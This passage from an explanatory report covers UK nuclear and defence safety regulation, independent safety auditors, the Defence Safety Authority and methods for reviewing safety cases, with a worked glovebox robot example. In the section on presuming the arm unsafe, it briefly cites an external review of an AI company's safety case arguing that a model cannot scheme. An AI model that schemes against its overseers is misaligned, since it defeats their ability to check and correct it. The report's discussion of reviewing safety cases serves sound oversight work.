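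- From July to September it consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles, the framework its inspectors use to judge safety cases. Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives December as the expected date for the final version. ONR (2026) has left open the possibility of revising them again soon afterwards.
- It has also published a policy on "relevant good practice", the established standards that inspectors draw on, which makes clear that the law does not prescribe them.

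Licensees have longer to change their own methods. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that in March senior executives from the operators promised simpler safety cases, with new methods fully in place by mid-2027.

Structural reform is incomplete. In September 2026, ONR was still acting as interim lead regulator until legislation could create the commission, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The government had promised final plans for the merger with DNSR by autumn. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including on the definition of risk, were more than 90 days late. The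 reforms are too recent for anyone to know whether shorter safety cases are easier to review or just leave more out.

### AI in nuclear plants

ONR and the Environment Agency have tried out regulating AI in a "sandbox", where companies and regulators work through a new technology before anyone applies to use it. Their pilot, which they reported on in 2023, considered two uses of AI: helping engineers assess the condition of a plant's structures, and controlling robots in confined spaces such as gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material).

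These applications need different safety arguments. A robot that moves wrongly can cause damage immediately, but engineers can limit its speed, force and reach with ordinary hardware that does not depend on the AI. A tool that misjudges the condition of a weld may do no harm for years, and perhaps nobody will notice the mistake until the weld fails.

Suppose a licensee wants to use AI to look for cracks in ultrasonic scans of its pipework. The independent assessor would first need to know how much the safety case relies on the tool. A mistake mostly causes delay if an inspector still reads every scan and the AI only sets the order, but it could leave a cracked pipe in service if the AI can clear scans that nobody else will read. The risk is harder to judge when an inspector confirms the AI's answer, because an inspector who has seen the tool get the last 500 scans right may stop checking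 properly.

The assessor would then have to judge the test results. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than one crack in a thousand, the licensee would have to test it on about 3,000 cracked samples without a single miss. This is because a tool that did miss one in a thousand would still have roughly a 5% chance of finding all 3,000:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The calculation also assumes that the test cracks are representative of those in the plant and that the tool was not trained on them. Serious cracks in nuclear pipework are rare, so many of the samples would probably be artificial. The assessor would need to know how closely these resemble real cracks, and who decided which scans contained a crack. If a supplier wants to keep its training data secret, the assessor should refuse to rely on results they cannot check.

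The existing licence conditions could handle several of these problems. Under condition 23, the safety case could restrict the tool to the types of weld and scanner that the tests covered. Condition 22, on modifications, should apply whenever the supplier retrains the tool, because a new version may miss cracks that the old one found. Condition 12 would oblige the licensee to find a review team that understands both machine learning and welds, and few people know both subjects well.

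AI may also change how people write and review safety cases. Fingleton recommended it as a tool for safety experts, and the UK government wants a Nuclear Digital Programme to encourage "expert-led AI‑enabled safety analysis". AI could help a peer reviewer find contradictions in thousands of pages. But if the writers of a safety case used a tool to list the hazards, and the reviewer then uses the same tool, it may miss the same hazards both times. Peer reviewers should therefore list the hazards themselves before they consult the tool, and record which tools they and the writers used.

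## Independent safety auditors and the Defence Safety Authority

The Ministry of Defence buys and operates military equipment, and it also regulates much of that equipment's safety. Independent scrutiny comes mainly from two sources. An Independent Safety Auditor (ISA) is usually a consultancy that examines one project under contract. It normally comes from outside the ministry but cannot make the ministry act on its findings. The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) is a permanent body within the ministry that writes safety rules for the whole of defence, enforces them and investigates accidents.

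### Auditor, assessor or adviser

The auditor's role came from nuclear power. It first appeared in Interim Defence Standard 00-56, which the ministry published in 1991. Froome and his colleague Robin Bloomfield were the main authors, under a contract from the ministry's submarine directorate. They drew on their experience in the health and safety department of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that then ran the power stations of England and Wales. That department reviewed safety and dealt with the nuclear regulator, and it was separate from the people who ran the stations up to board level.

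Defence had no statutory safety regulator in 1991, so the auditor was also meant to do some of a regulator's work. The contractor was expected to appoint the auditor, because the ministry regarded safety as largely the contractor's job. As the law changed and the ministry accepted more responsibility, its own project teams took over most of the appointments.

Froome and Bloomfield had called the new role "independent safety assessor". Late in the drafting, a steering committee changed "assessor" to "auditor", and Froome blamed this for years of confusion about what the role involved. He argued that safety is a property of the equipment and that nobody can judge it from the production process alone. He expected auditors to spend most of their time reviewing documents and doing their own analysis.

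The overlap between auditing and advising added to the confusion. Newer standards set goals and left project teams to work out how to meet them, so by 2005 teams increasingly wanted the auditor to tell them what the standards meant. Some also hired safety advisers, whose title has the same initials, ISA. In 2011, DE&S recommended that projects write "Independent Safety Auditor" in full so that nobody would mistake an adviser for an auditor.

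At that time, the auditor's job still depended on what the project was building. Ship projects needed an auditor unless they were simple or safe enough for a waiver, and the ministry expected the auditor to endorse the safety case report. For land equipment, the ministry recommended an auditor only where the risk or complexity was significant. Higher-risk aircraft systems needed an audit of the process and a separate technical evaluation of the evidence. In defence nuclear work, such as on a submarine reactor, the auditor had a much narrower job than on a ship project. The auditor examined only the process, and independent peer reviewers judged the substance, as they do at civil power stations.

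### What the current rules require

Part 1 of Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines the auditor as a person or team "from an independent organisation" who works on the ministry's behalf. The auditor checks whether safety work follows the plan and achieves its aims, and whether the results are "correct, valid and fit for purpose", so the role includes assessment as well as auditing.

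The standard also says that the ministry, not the contractor, appoints the auditor, but it doesn't oblige the ministry to appoint one. It sets requirements for contractors, who must give the auditor, "if one is appointed", reasonable access to their safety data. Contractors must also warn the ministry early about anything they cannot share, for example because of foreign export controls.

Contractors must appoint their own safety auditor, who can be an employee but must be independent of the parts of the company under audit. This auditor checks whether the contractor has carried out its safety management plan. The ministry's auditor can also assess whether the plan was good enough. A project that has only the contractor's auditor may get little more than the process audit that Haddon-Cave criticised after the Nimrod crash. Under the guidance it published alongside the standard, the Ministry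 of Defence can adapt the clauses to each contract, but those on safety management, which include audits, should always apply.

The 2023 edition changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", to avoid commercial arguments about what a contractor had promised. It did less to meet Haddon-Cave's call for a new definition of a safety case, which must still be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

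For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying and is now part of the DSA, requires an independent view. Its *Regulatory Article (RA) 5012* (2022) sets requirements for assessing whether a type of aircraft is safe to fly, including "independent evaluation and assurance". The Authority has since issued a second version. In military aviation, only the document covering the whole air system counts as a safety case, and contractors supply "safety assessments" to support it. A contractor's assessment of an engine can be sound and still not cover how the engine affects the rest of the aircraft, so someone independent needs to look at the whole system as well as its parts.

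### How a project appoints its auditor

In October 2015 the Ministry of Defence wanted an independent safety auditor for the Interim Deployable Air Surveillance and Control System, which an RAF unit was going to use to manage air battles and provide air traffic services. Because of this use, the system came under the aviation rules, which required the project's team leader to have its safety cases independently audited. The ministry's *Statement of Work for Independent Safety Auditor* (2015) describes the job in detail.

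The project team usually chooses the auditor and signs the contract. In 2011 DE&S told teams to hire from a list of firms that the ministry had already judged competent. A team could also tell its contractor to hire the auditor, if the team approved the choice. DE&S's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016) announced a fuller guide, which included advice on judging the auditor's work.

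For the air surveillance system, the auditor had to be independent of the ministry, and in particular of the project team, its suppliers and its safety consultants. Each auditor needed a relevant degree, chartered membership of a professional institution, and acceptance by name from the project's safety manager. The safety manager therefore had a say in who would examine the project's safety work, including the manager's own.

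The auditor had four weeks to write an audit plan and get the safety manager to accept it. The ministry could send back one round of comments.

The auditor's work started before the ministry had chosen a supplier. The auditor was to attend three two-day workshops to identify hazards and estimate risks, eight working-group meetings, and three meetings of the project's safety committee. The auditor was also to comment on each of the project's safety documents within ten working days of receiving it. This early involvement gave the auditor a good chance to notice missing safety requirements while they were still cheap to add.

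The auditor also helped choose the supplier, as one of three people who would mark the safety answers in up to five preliminary questionnaires and three full bids. DE&S allows this but tells projects to take care that it doesn't compromise the auditor's independence. An experienced auditor may well spot a weak bid that the other markers would miss. But if the same person later finds a serious fault in the winner's equipment, it may look as though they marked the bid too generously. Since all this work came before the main investment decision, the ministry could have avoided the problem by hiring a different auditor for the next stage.

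**Reporting.** The auditor had to send a report to the safety committee ten working days before each meeting. The safety manager could comment on drafts of the audit plan, but the contract exempted audit reports from this review because they contained independent advice. This exemption is valuable because project staff have a reason to ask for softer wording. As a further protection, DE&S recommends that auditors send their reports to the contractor and the project manager at the same time.

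Other parts of the contract weaken this protection. Everything the auditor delivered needed the safety manager's acceptance, and the auditor worked "under the direction and control" of the safety manager or a delegate. That phrase covers harmless matters, such as the dates of meetings, but also which hazards the auditor looks at. A better contract would have given the safety manager control of the audit's administration and the auditor control of its content.

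Auditors log the problems they find and track them until they are resolved, but they cannot stop a project. The customer may overrule the auditor, though DE&S wants the customer to record a robust justification. If the auditor and contractor reach deadlock, a safety management office elsewhere in the ministry can advise them, but the project team decides. The 2023 standard obliges contractors to fix "agreed" problems from an audit, which leaves the ministry and the contractor to negotiate the rest.

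An outside auditor on these terms is closer to the strict requirement than most nuclear peer reviewers are, because the firm neither makes nor operates the equipment. The weakness is that the project team picks the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

### How the DSA came about

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), created after the Nimrod crash, was the model for the DSA. The Ministry of Defence's *MAA Charter* called it "independent and autonomous" but kept it inside the ministry. The MAA's head reported to the ministry's second most senior civil servant and attended the departmental safety board, but was not formally accountable to that board.

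In 2011 Lord Levene's report on defence reform recommended a single body for all the Ministry of Defence's safety regulators. According to the ministry's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*, that body, the Defence Safety Authority, took over the Military Aviation Authority and the other regulators on 1 April 2015. It also became responsible for inquiries into safety-related deaths and major losses of equipment.

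The DSA's authority comes from a charter that the Defence Secretary signs. The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2015) described it as both an "internal Regulator" and a provider of "3rd party assurance", which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of third party. The opening of the 2023 charter uses neither phrase and calls the DSA "the independent regulator, investigator and assurer". The ministry was right to drop the claim about third-party assurance, but "internal" was accurate and useful to readers.

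Both charters say that the DSA will not face "undue financial, political, or operational pressures", so someone has to judge how much pressure is undue. The 2023 version also requires the ministry to give the DSA sufficient resources, and requires the DSA's head to be a three-star military officer, such as an air marshal or vice-admiral.

### Rules, enforcement and investigations

The Defence Safety Authority's *About us* page lists aviation, nuclear, maritime, land, ordnance and explosives, and fire safety among the subjects it regulates. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator handles the nuclear regulation.

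Most of the DSA's regulations fill gaps in civil law. Parliament has exempted the armed forces from some safety legislation, and other legislation doesn't deal adequately with dangerous military activities. Where civil law applies, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, and ONR can also inspect the ministry.

Everyone in defence must follow the DSA's regulations unless it grants a waiver or exemption. The DSA can take enforcement action against anyone who breaks them, and its head reports on this to the ministry's senior safety committee. But the DSA gets these powers from a charter issued by the minister in charge of the organisation it regulates. Its authority over a general or an admiral therefore depends heavily on the minister's support.

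Some regulators within the DSA have weaker mandates than others. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 raised the question of strengthening the Defence Maritime Regulator. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Safety Authority* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard said the regulator was developing options with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and people across defence, for consideration by April 2026. These consultations are probably necessary, but they let the organisations that the regulator oversees influence its future power over them.

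The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) investigates accidents through the Defence Accident Investigation Branch. *DSA 01.4 Investigations* describes the branch's work as independent and "no-blame", meaning it tries to find out what went wrong rather than whom to punish. This encourages witnesses to admit mistakes. The DSA's head also convenes formal service inquiries into safety-related deaths and serious injuries.

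The DSA both regulates safety and investigates accidents, so if a soldier dies because a DSA rule was inadequate or DSA inspectors missed a fault, the DSA has to investigate itself. British civil aviation avoids this problem by keeping its accident investigators separate from the Civil Aviation Authority.

### The arrangement in 2026

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), dated 1 September, sets out who manages safety and who checks them. The "Safety Function" is the staff and systems the ministry uses to set safety policy and see whether it works. A Director of Defence Safety and Support leads it. The DSA sits outside the Safety Function, so it does not write the ministry safety policies that it can criticise. The ministry's *HS&EP Operating Model* (2021) already put a separate director in charge of the safety management system.

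For military activities such as flying or live firing, the ministry uses the "three lines of defence" model. The unit doing the work checks itself, a headquarters or safety centre in the same part of defence checks the unit, and the DSA provides the third line. Fingleton had criticised the defence nuclear regulator for acting as a third line when regulators are supposed to stand outside the model. The ministry now gives the third-line role to the DSA as a whole. Managers may come to treat the DSA as part of their own checking system and do less checking themselves.

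The DSA's head answers to the Defence Secretary through the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. The Permanent Secretary has several other safety jobs:

- overseeing the safety management system on the Defence Secretary's behalf
- owning safety as one of the ministry's principal risks
- leading the Department of State, one of the four areas of defence whose activities the DSA checks
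- chairing the Defence Safety Committee, the ministry's senior forum for safety
- receiving disputes when the DSA wants a regulation that others in the ministry oppose.

Each job is reasonable for the head of a department, but the combination is awkward. If the DSA reports that the ministry manages safety badly, it is criticising the Permanent Secretary's own work, and the Permanent Secretary is also its formal route to the minister. When a regulation is in dispute, the Permanent Secretary "may choose" to discuss the dispute with the committee and then with ministers.

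The DSA's head briefs senior leaders on inquiries, enforcement and current safety problems at each meeting of the Defence Safety Committee, which he attends as a "non-executive independent advisor". Most of the committee's members run the organisations whose safety it discusses, although one is a non-executive director with safety experience. The committee can challenge the heads of these organisations but does not decide how to spend money on reducing the risks.

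If a commander cannot reduce a risk to a level that is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the Ministry of Defence requires the matter to go to the Defence Secretary. The activity should stop unless a minister has already endorsed an overwhelming operational reason to continue. The area's senior leader and the safety director must be told of any such case. The model has no such requirement for the DSA, whose opinion would be especially useful then.

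A separate Defence Nuclear Board, chaired by the Defence Secretary, oversees the safety of nuclear work. This brings the minister closer to the problems, but the minister is also responsible for keeping the nuclear deterrent in service.

### Whether the DSA is a third party

The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) states on its web page that it is part of the Ministry of Defence, which operates the systems the DSA regulates. The DSA is therefore not a third party in the strict sense.

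The ministry defends the arrangement by arguing that independence depends on what people do and whom they answer to, not only on who employs them. DSA staff do not run the activities they regulate, and the charter protects them from undue pressure. They have no contract to lose if they upset a project team. The DSA also reports each year on safety across defence. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report* for 2025–26 describes its purpose as helping the Defence Secretary and the Defence Board judge whether the ministry is carrying out its safety policy. This gives the Defence Secretary and the Board a source of information other than the commanders and managers responsible for the risks.

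The DSA's position also helps it recruit people who know the work. Its present head, Alan Gillespie, took over in November 2024. His official biography, *Air Marshal Alan Gillespie CBE MA BSc RAF*, lists command of an air base and several operational forces, and time as director of the Military Aviation Authority. He is unlikely to be fooled by a weak account of how a squadron manages risk, but he is also judging organisations in which he spent his career. An officer in his role who hoped for another senior military post would have a financial interest in staying on good terms with the service chiefs, though this matters less to someone about to retire.

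Critics can point out that a minister can presumably change the charter without passing a law, and that the ministry controls the DSA's budget. Fingleton's proposal to move defence nuclear regulation into ONR suggests that at least some of the DSA's work could be done outside the ministry. HSE and ONR already deal with parts of defence, so secrecy does not rule out external regulation altogether.

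The DSA seems better described as a strong internal regulator. It is well placed to find out that a regiment is ignoring the rules, but much less well placed to say publicly that the government is asking the armed forces to do too much with too little money. Parliament could narrow this gap by putting the DSA's charter into law. Sooner than that, the ministry could let the DSA take disputes directly to the Defence Secretary, and could publish the outcome where security allows.

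### AI in military systems

The Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. JSPs, or Joint Service Publications, are instructions for the ministry's own staff. The ministry acknowledges in its 2023 safety standard that contractors are unlikely to be able to apply such policies directly. It expects contractors to derive specific safety requirements from the relevant ones, with the ministry's help. If both sides overlook a requirement, the contractor may never produce the evidence an independent auditor would need.

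Different officials also seem to be responsible for AI policy and safety policy. The 2026 Operating Model lists the safety director's main policies, and JSP 936 is not among them. An auditor on an AI project may therefore need to ask two groups of officials what the rules mean.

The safety standard contains several notes on machine learning. Contractors normally have to trace each safety requirement through to the part of the design that meets it. For example, the air surveillance system might be required never to label a civil airliner as hostile. An auditor could find the code that checks for this in an ordinary program, but a trained model may have no such code, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. The standard recognises that tracing may be impossible and calls for "alternative arguments", but leaves the people on the project to decide what is good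 enough. Test results would be the obvious substitute, and the auditor would have to judge whether the tests included enough airliners in unusual situations, such as flying off course without a working radio.

Contractors must also keep enough information for someone else to review and repeat their safety analysis. According to the standard, this is hard for machine-learning systems because their data sets are large and change quickly, so contractors should discuss it with the ministry early. An auditor may be unable to find out why a model makes a particular mistake if the contractor has already discarded an old training set.

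The Ministry of Defence also notes that an AI system may pass uncertain information to other equipment. For example, a display might show an aircraft as 80% likely to be hostile. The standard therefore puts more weight on the "command summary", a short version of the safety case for the officer in charge. The auditor should check whether officers understand what the figure means, and whether about 80% of the aircraft given that score are in fact hostile.

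Few people are qualified to do this work. If there is no formal training in a new technology yet, the standard lets contractors rely on skills from related fields and bring in outside advice. The standard does not apply to auditors' contracts, so it sets no equivalent requirement for the ministry's auditor. Under the 2015 contract, an auditor with a relevant degree and no experience of machine learning could have qualified, and would have had ten working days to comment on a document about a model, even if the model had taken years to build.

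DE&S gives novelty as one reason for appointing an auditor, so most AI systems that could kill someone should have one. Where the rules let a project go without an auditor, DE&S says the team should record and justify its decision. For an AI system, that justification should come from someone who understands the technology and is not responsible for the project's budget.

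## How a reviewer finds omissions and bias

To find what a safety case leaves out, an auditor needs something to compare it with. The auditor has to prepare this before reading the case, because people struggle to think of hazards for themselves once they have seen somebody else's list. An auditor with ten days to comment may be tempted to start at page one and check each statement in turn, but this only finds errors in what the case says.

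Suppose a nuclear site wants to put a robot arm in a glovebox that people also reach into. An AI vision system uses a camera to detect hands and stops the arm when one enters its path. If the system failed, the arm could injure the operator, or tear a glove and let radioactive material out. According to the safety case, the system misses fewer than 1 hand in 10,000. A reviewer would assess a real machine in much the same way as this example.

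### Presume that the arm is unsafe

The reviewer starts by presuming that the arm will hurt somebody, and leaves it to the authors to show otherwise. Leveson recommends trying to show that a system is unsafe, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to an AI company's safety case. The presumption matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody has tested the camera in poor light, a reviewer who presumes the arm unsafe will treat this as a gap that someone presuming it safe would probably let pass.

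A reviewer who is determined to reject the arm can be biased too. One safeguard is to write down in advance what evidence would be good enough. The glovebox reviewer might require the trials to include every type of glove the site uses. This makes it harder for her to add a demand later because she dislikes the design, and harder for the authors to talk her into accepting a weaker test.

### List the hazards before reading the case

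The reviewer next reads a description of the arm and its surroundings, but not the authors' safety analysis, and lists the ways the arm could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do this analysis themselves and then compare it with the developer's. They also suggest that each member of a review team work alone before any group discussion, so that nobody's first idea steers the rest.

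The glovebox reviewer expects five hazards:

- The camera misses a hand.
- The system sees the hand but stops the arm too late.
- A power or signal failure leaves the arm moving.
- Radiation slowly darkens the camera lens, so the system misses more hands as it ages.
- The arm stops while pressing a hand against the glovebox wall, and stays there.

She finds only three of them in the safety case, which omits the darkening lens and the trapped hand. Its authors could easily overlook the trapped hand, because they assume throughout their argument that stopping the arm is safe.

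A hazard that seems to be missing may appear under another name, or the authors may have ruled it out for good reason in a supporting document, so the reviewer should ask them before she reports an omission. She should also look for hazards that the authors found and she missed. If there are several, her own list was poor, and she needs help from someone who knows gloveboxes better.

### Find out how the authors looked

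Two missing hazards out of five suggest that the authors searched badly and probably missed others that the reviewer has not thought of either. If they just add the lens and the trapped hand to their list, the case will look complete but the search will be no better. The reviewer therefore needs to know who looked for hazards and how.

A common method is the hazard and operability study, or Hazop. A team goes through the design and asks what would happen if each part did too much, too little or nothing, or acted at the wrong time. The glovebox project held a Hazop, but its attendance list shows six software engineers, a representative of the robot's manufacturer and nobody who uses a glovebox. An operator could have told the team that people rest a hand against the back wall while they wait for the arm. The Nimrod safety case also lacked input from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

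The reviewer should also ask which hazards the team considered and rejected. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues raised this point about a plan to store radioactive waste in Swiss clay. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the safety case left out the ones they rejected and their reasons. They also warn against arguing that a system has no other hazards because nobody has evidence of any. That argument is sound only if somebody has searched thoroughly for such evidence.

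A reviewer can also find clues in how the document was prepared. Buchan's *Adding Value to Independent Safety Assessment* lists problems that members of the nuclear industry's Peer Review Forum had met when people prepared safety cases. They include authors who could not get into the facility, a change of author during the project, poor drawings and the late appointment of the reviewer. Each is a reason to check the document more closely, though none proves that a hazard is missing.

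According to the UK nuclear industry's guide to peer review, review can do little about hazards that nobody has identified. That is true if the reviewer only reads the case, but the glovebox reviewer found two such hazards by making her own list. Review can still do little about hazards that neither she nor the authors can imagine. A new search that includes glovebox operators has a better chance of finding those, and the project is responsible for running it.

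### Follow a few claims down to their evidence

Few reviewers have time to check everything. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025) mention that a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. They repeat Kelly's warning that reviewers may have to dig for the argument like archaeologists and end up commenting mostly on the presentation. Froome noticed that many safety cases never state their argument, so the auditor has to work it out first. If the reviewer can't write the argument in half a page, she should probably send the case back.

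The reviewer then picks the claims the conclusion depends on most, and adds some at random in case she has misjudged which ones matter. The size of the random sample makes a big difference. If 6 of a case's 60 claims are badly supported, a random sample of 5 has a 42% chance of including at least one of them, while a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance.

The most important claim about the glovebox is that the system misses fewer than 1 hand in 10,000. The reviewer traces this claim to a test report of 3,000 trials with no misses. The claim apparently rests on the assumption that zero misses shows a rate below 1 in 10,000, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that.

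As with the AI tool for finding cracks in pipework, 3,000 trials without a miss support only a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, which is ten times weaker than the authors' claim. For any number *n* of independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound is the miss rate *p* at which such a run would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how little the trials reveal about smaller differences. It assumes that operators put a hand in the arm's path 5,000 times a year.

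| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 3,000 trials | Average misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5 |

A system five times worse than claimed would pass more than a fifth of the time. Supporting the claim would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the system missed one hand in those 30,000, the upper bound on its miss rate would rise to about 1 in 6,300, and supporting the claim would take about 47,000 trials in total, with no further misses.

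This arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the project team filmed 30 hand movements and played each one to the system 100 times with slightly different lighting. The 3,000 trials would then contain only 30 different movements. If the lighting made no difference, the rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 10 for a new movement. The evidence is probably equivalent to between 30 and 3,000 independent trials, and the reviewer can't say where in that range without examining the films.

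Barrett and colleagues separate three questions about tests like these: whether they measure the right ability, whether the results are sound, and whether the results carry over to real use. The glovebox trials do poorly on the third because they all used a new lens and black gloves, while the site also has white gloves. Another 27,000 trials of the same kind would satisfy the rule of three but would not test performance with white gloves.

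### Test the assumptions that matter most

A safety case may rest on dozens of assumptions, most of them harmless. The reviewer can sort them by asking how easily each could be wrong and how that would affect the conclusion.

The glovebox engineers assume that the system needs 0.2 seconds to notice a hand and stop the arm. The arm moves at half a metre per second, so it travels at most 10 centimetres in that time. The system reacts when a hand comes within 15 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 5 centimetres if the 0.2 seconds is right. But the engineers measured that delay on a computer that was doing nothing else. The computer at the glovebox also records video, and when the reviewer asks for a measurement there, the delay sometimes reaches 0.4 seconds. The arm can then travel 20 centimetres and hit the hand, even though the camera detected it.

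Assumptions about people are harder to measure. Froome writes that auditors often do their own human-factors analysis of how people will actually use the equipment. In the glovebox, operators who have watched the arm stop hundreds of times may become less careful about reaching in. If they put a hand in its path 15,000 times a year instead of 5,000, there will be three times as many misses, even though the system is as reliable as before. The reviewer could ask the site to count how often people reach in during the first few months, and to say in advance what number would reopen the safety case.

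### Turn doubts into defeaters

A vague criticism such as "the testing seems thin" is hard to answer and easy for a busy project team to ignore. A defeater is a more specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a particular step in the argument. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds, taken from a standard notation for safety arguments. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a film of the system failing to detect a hand in a white glove. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if every trial used a new lens, the trials don't show that the system works with a darkened one, although it might.

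Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, describe a simple format with three parts: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. For the lens, the reviewer could write:

- **What:** Radiation darkens the lens, and nobody has tested the system with a darkened one.
- **Where:** The claim that the system misses fewer than 1 hand in 10,000 throughout its life.
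- **Why:** A darker image may make a black glove harder to tell from the background.

The authors now know which claim to defend and what evidence would help. They might test the system with a lens from an old glovebox camera, or limit the claim to the lens's first six months.

Authors can list defeaters in their own safety cases, but they may choose weak ones that are easy to rebut. *Defeater Cards* (2026) describes such doubts as "confidence-inflating". It recommends recording the reasons for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do, and says this matters most when a defeater is dismissed. A reviewer can learn a lot from the dismissed defeaters. For example, if the authors dropped the white gloves because "operators prefer black", she can ask the operators whether they do.

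### Build a counter-case

Authors can often answer defeaters one at a time without addressing the larger problem. A counter-case combines those doubts into a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues brainstormed several possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

The glovebox reviewer might argue as follows. The trials do not rule out a miss rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean about five misses a year. They used new lenses, so the rate could get worse as the lenses age. When the system does see a hand, it sometimes stops the arm too late, and an arm that stops in the wrong place can trap the hand. The authors have therefore not shown that an operator can safely share the glovebox with the arm.

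The reviewer only has to show that the authors have not shown the arm to be safe enough. She doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. But her counter-case needs evidence as much as their safety case does, and she can become as attached to it as they are to theirs. The authors should get a chance to reply before she reports, because they may know something she doesn't, such as that the site replaces its lenses every month.

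### Grade the findings and resolve them

The reviewer grades each comment to show which ones matter, because a list of 80 comments in page order is almost useless to the person who has to decide about the arm. A reservation is a fault that stops the reviewer from supporting the proposal until the authors resolve it. An observation is a weakness that the authors should answer, though it would not change the conclusion. Minor comments cover slips such as spelling mistakes and wrong page numbers.

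| Finding | Grade | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The trials support 1 miss in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000 | Reservation | More trials, or a weaker claim and another safeguard |
| The hazard search missed the darkening lens and the trapped hand | Reservation | A new search that includes glovebox operators |
| The stopping time comes from a different computer | Reservation | Measurements at the glovebox, and a larger stopping distance if necessary |
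| The Hazop team rejected one hazard without giving a reason | Observation | A written reason that the reviewer finds convincing |
| A diagram gives the wrong model number for the camera | Minor | A correction |

A finding's grade depends on how people will use the document. The wrong model number would be more than a minor error if the site's staff used the diagram to order spare cameras. Several observations can together justify a reservation, for example if they all show that nobody keeps proper records of changes to the software. Project teams have a reason to prefer lower grades, so the reviewer should set the grades herself and explain any that she later changes.

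The authors can resolve a finding by changing the design, producing better evidence, narrowing the claim or showing that the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer should see the result before she closes the finding. If the authors only promise to run more trials next year, the finding stays open, much as the Nimrod's hazards stayed open when BAE recommended further work.

A change made to resolve one finding can create others. Suppose the project adds a touch sensor that also stops the arm, and the sensor fails 1 time in 100. The authors multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100 and claim that both will fail together only 1 time in 100,000. This is correct only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If both depend on the same computer, one crash could disable them together, so the reviewer has to trace the new claim to its evidence, as she did the old one. If she and the authors still disagree, she takes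 the matter above the project, and in civil nuclear power it may eventually reach ONR.

At the end, the reviewer should go back to the doubts she wrote down at the beginning. Barrett and colleagues did this and found a few significant points they had never followed up.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work apart can estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose Anna finds 12 faults in the glovebox case and Ben finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, so he seems to notice about half of the faults. If his 10 findings are half of all the faults, there must be about 20:

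12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If Anna and Ben had shared 5 findings instead of 6, the estimate would be 24 faults, with 7 still to find. If they had shared 7, it would be about 17, with 2 still to find.

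The method also assumes that Ben is as likely to notice a fault Anna found as one she missed. Shared training breaks this assumption. Suppose Anna and Ben are both software engineers, and the case contains 10 further faults about radiation that neither would recognise. Their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 faults still to find. Obvious faults have a similar effect, because both reviewers find them and the overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was.

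Software engineers have tried more elaborate versions of the method on code and design documents. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be far too low. A high estimate from two reviewers of a safety case is therefore a reason to keep looking, but a low one is not a reason to stop. Pairing a software engineer with a radiation specialist would make the estimate more trustworthy, and would probably also reveal more faults. Both would need to review the whole document, because if they divided it they would share almost no findings and the estimate would be far too high.

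### How well review works

Greenwell and colleagues provide some of the few figures on real safety cases. Two of them separately read three published cases and marked every piece of reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared their findings and agreed on a final list for each case.

| Subject of the safety case | Pages reviewed | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Different fallacies agreed |
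|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across the whole of European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

All three safety cases contained faulty reasoning, though two were preliminary. The case about vertical distance gave four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The airspace case based its claim that the whole was safe on the safety of each region, and left out aircraft passing between regions.

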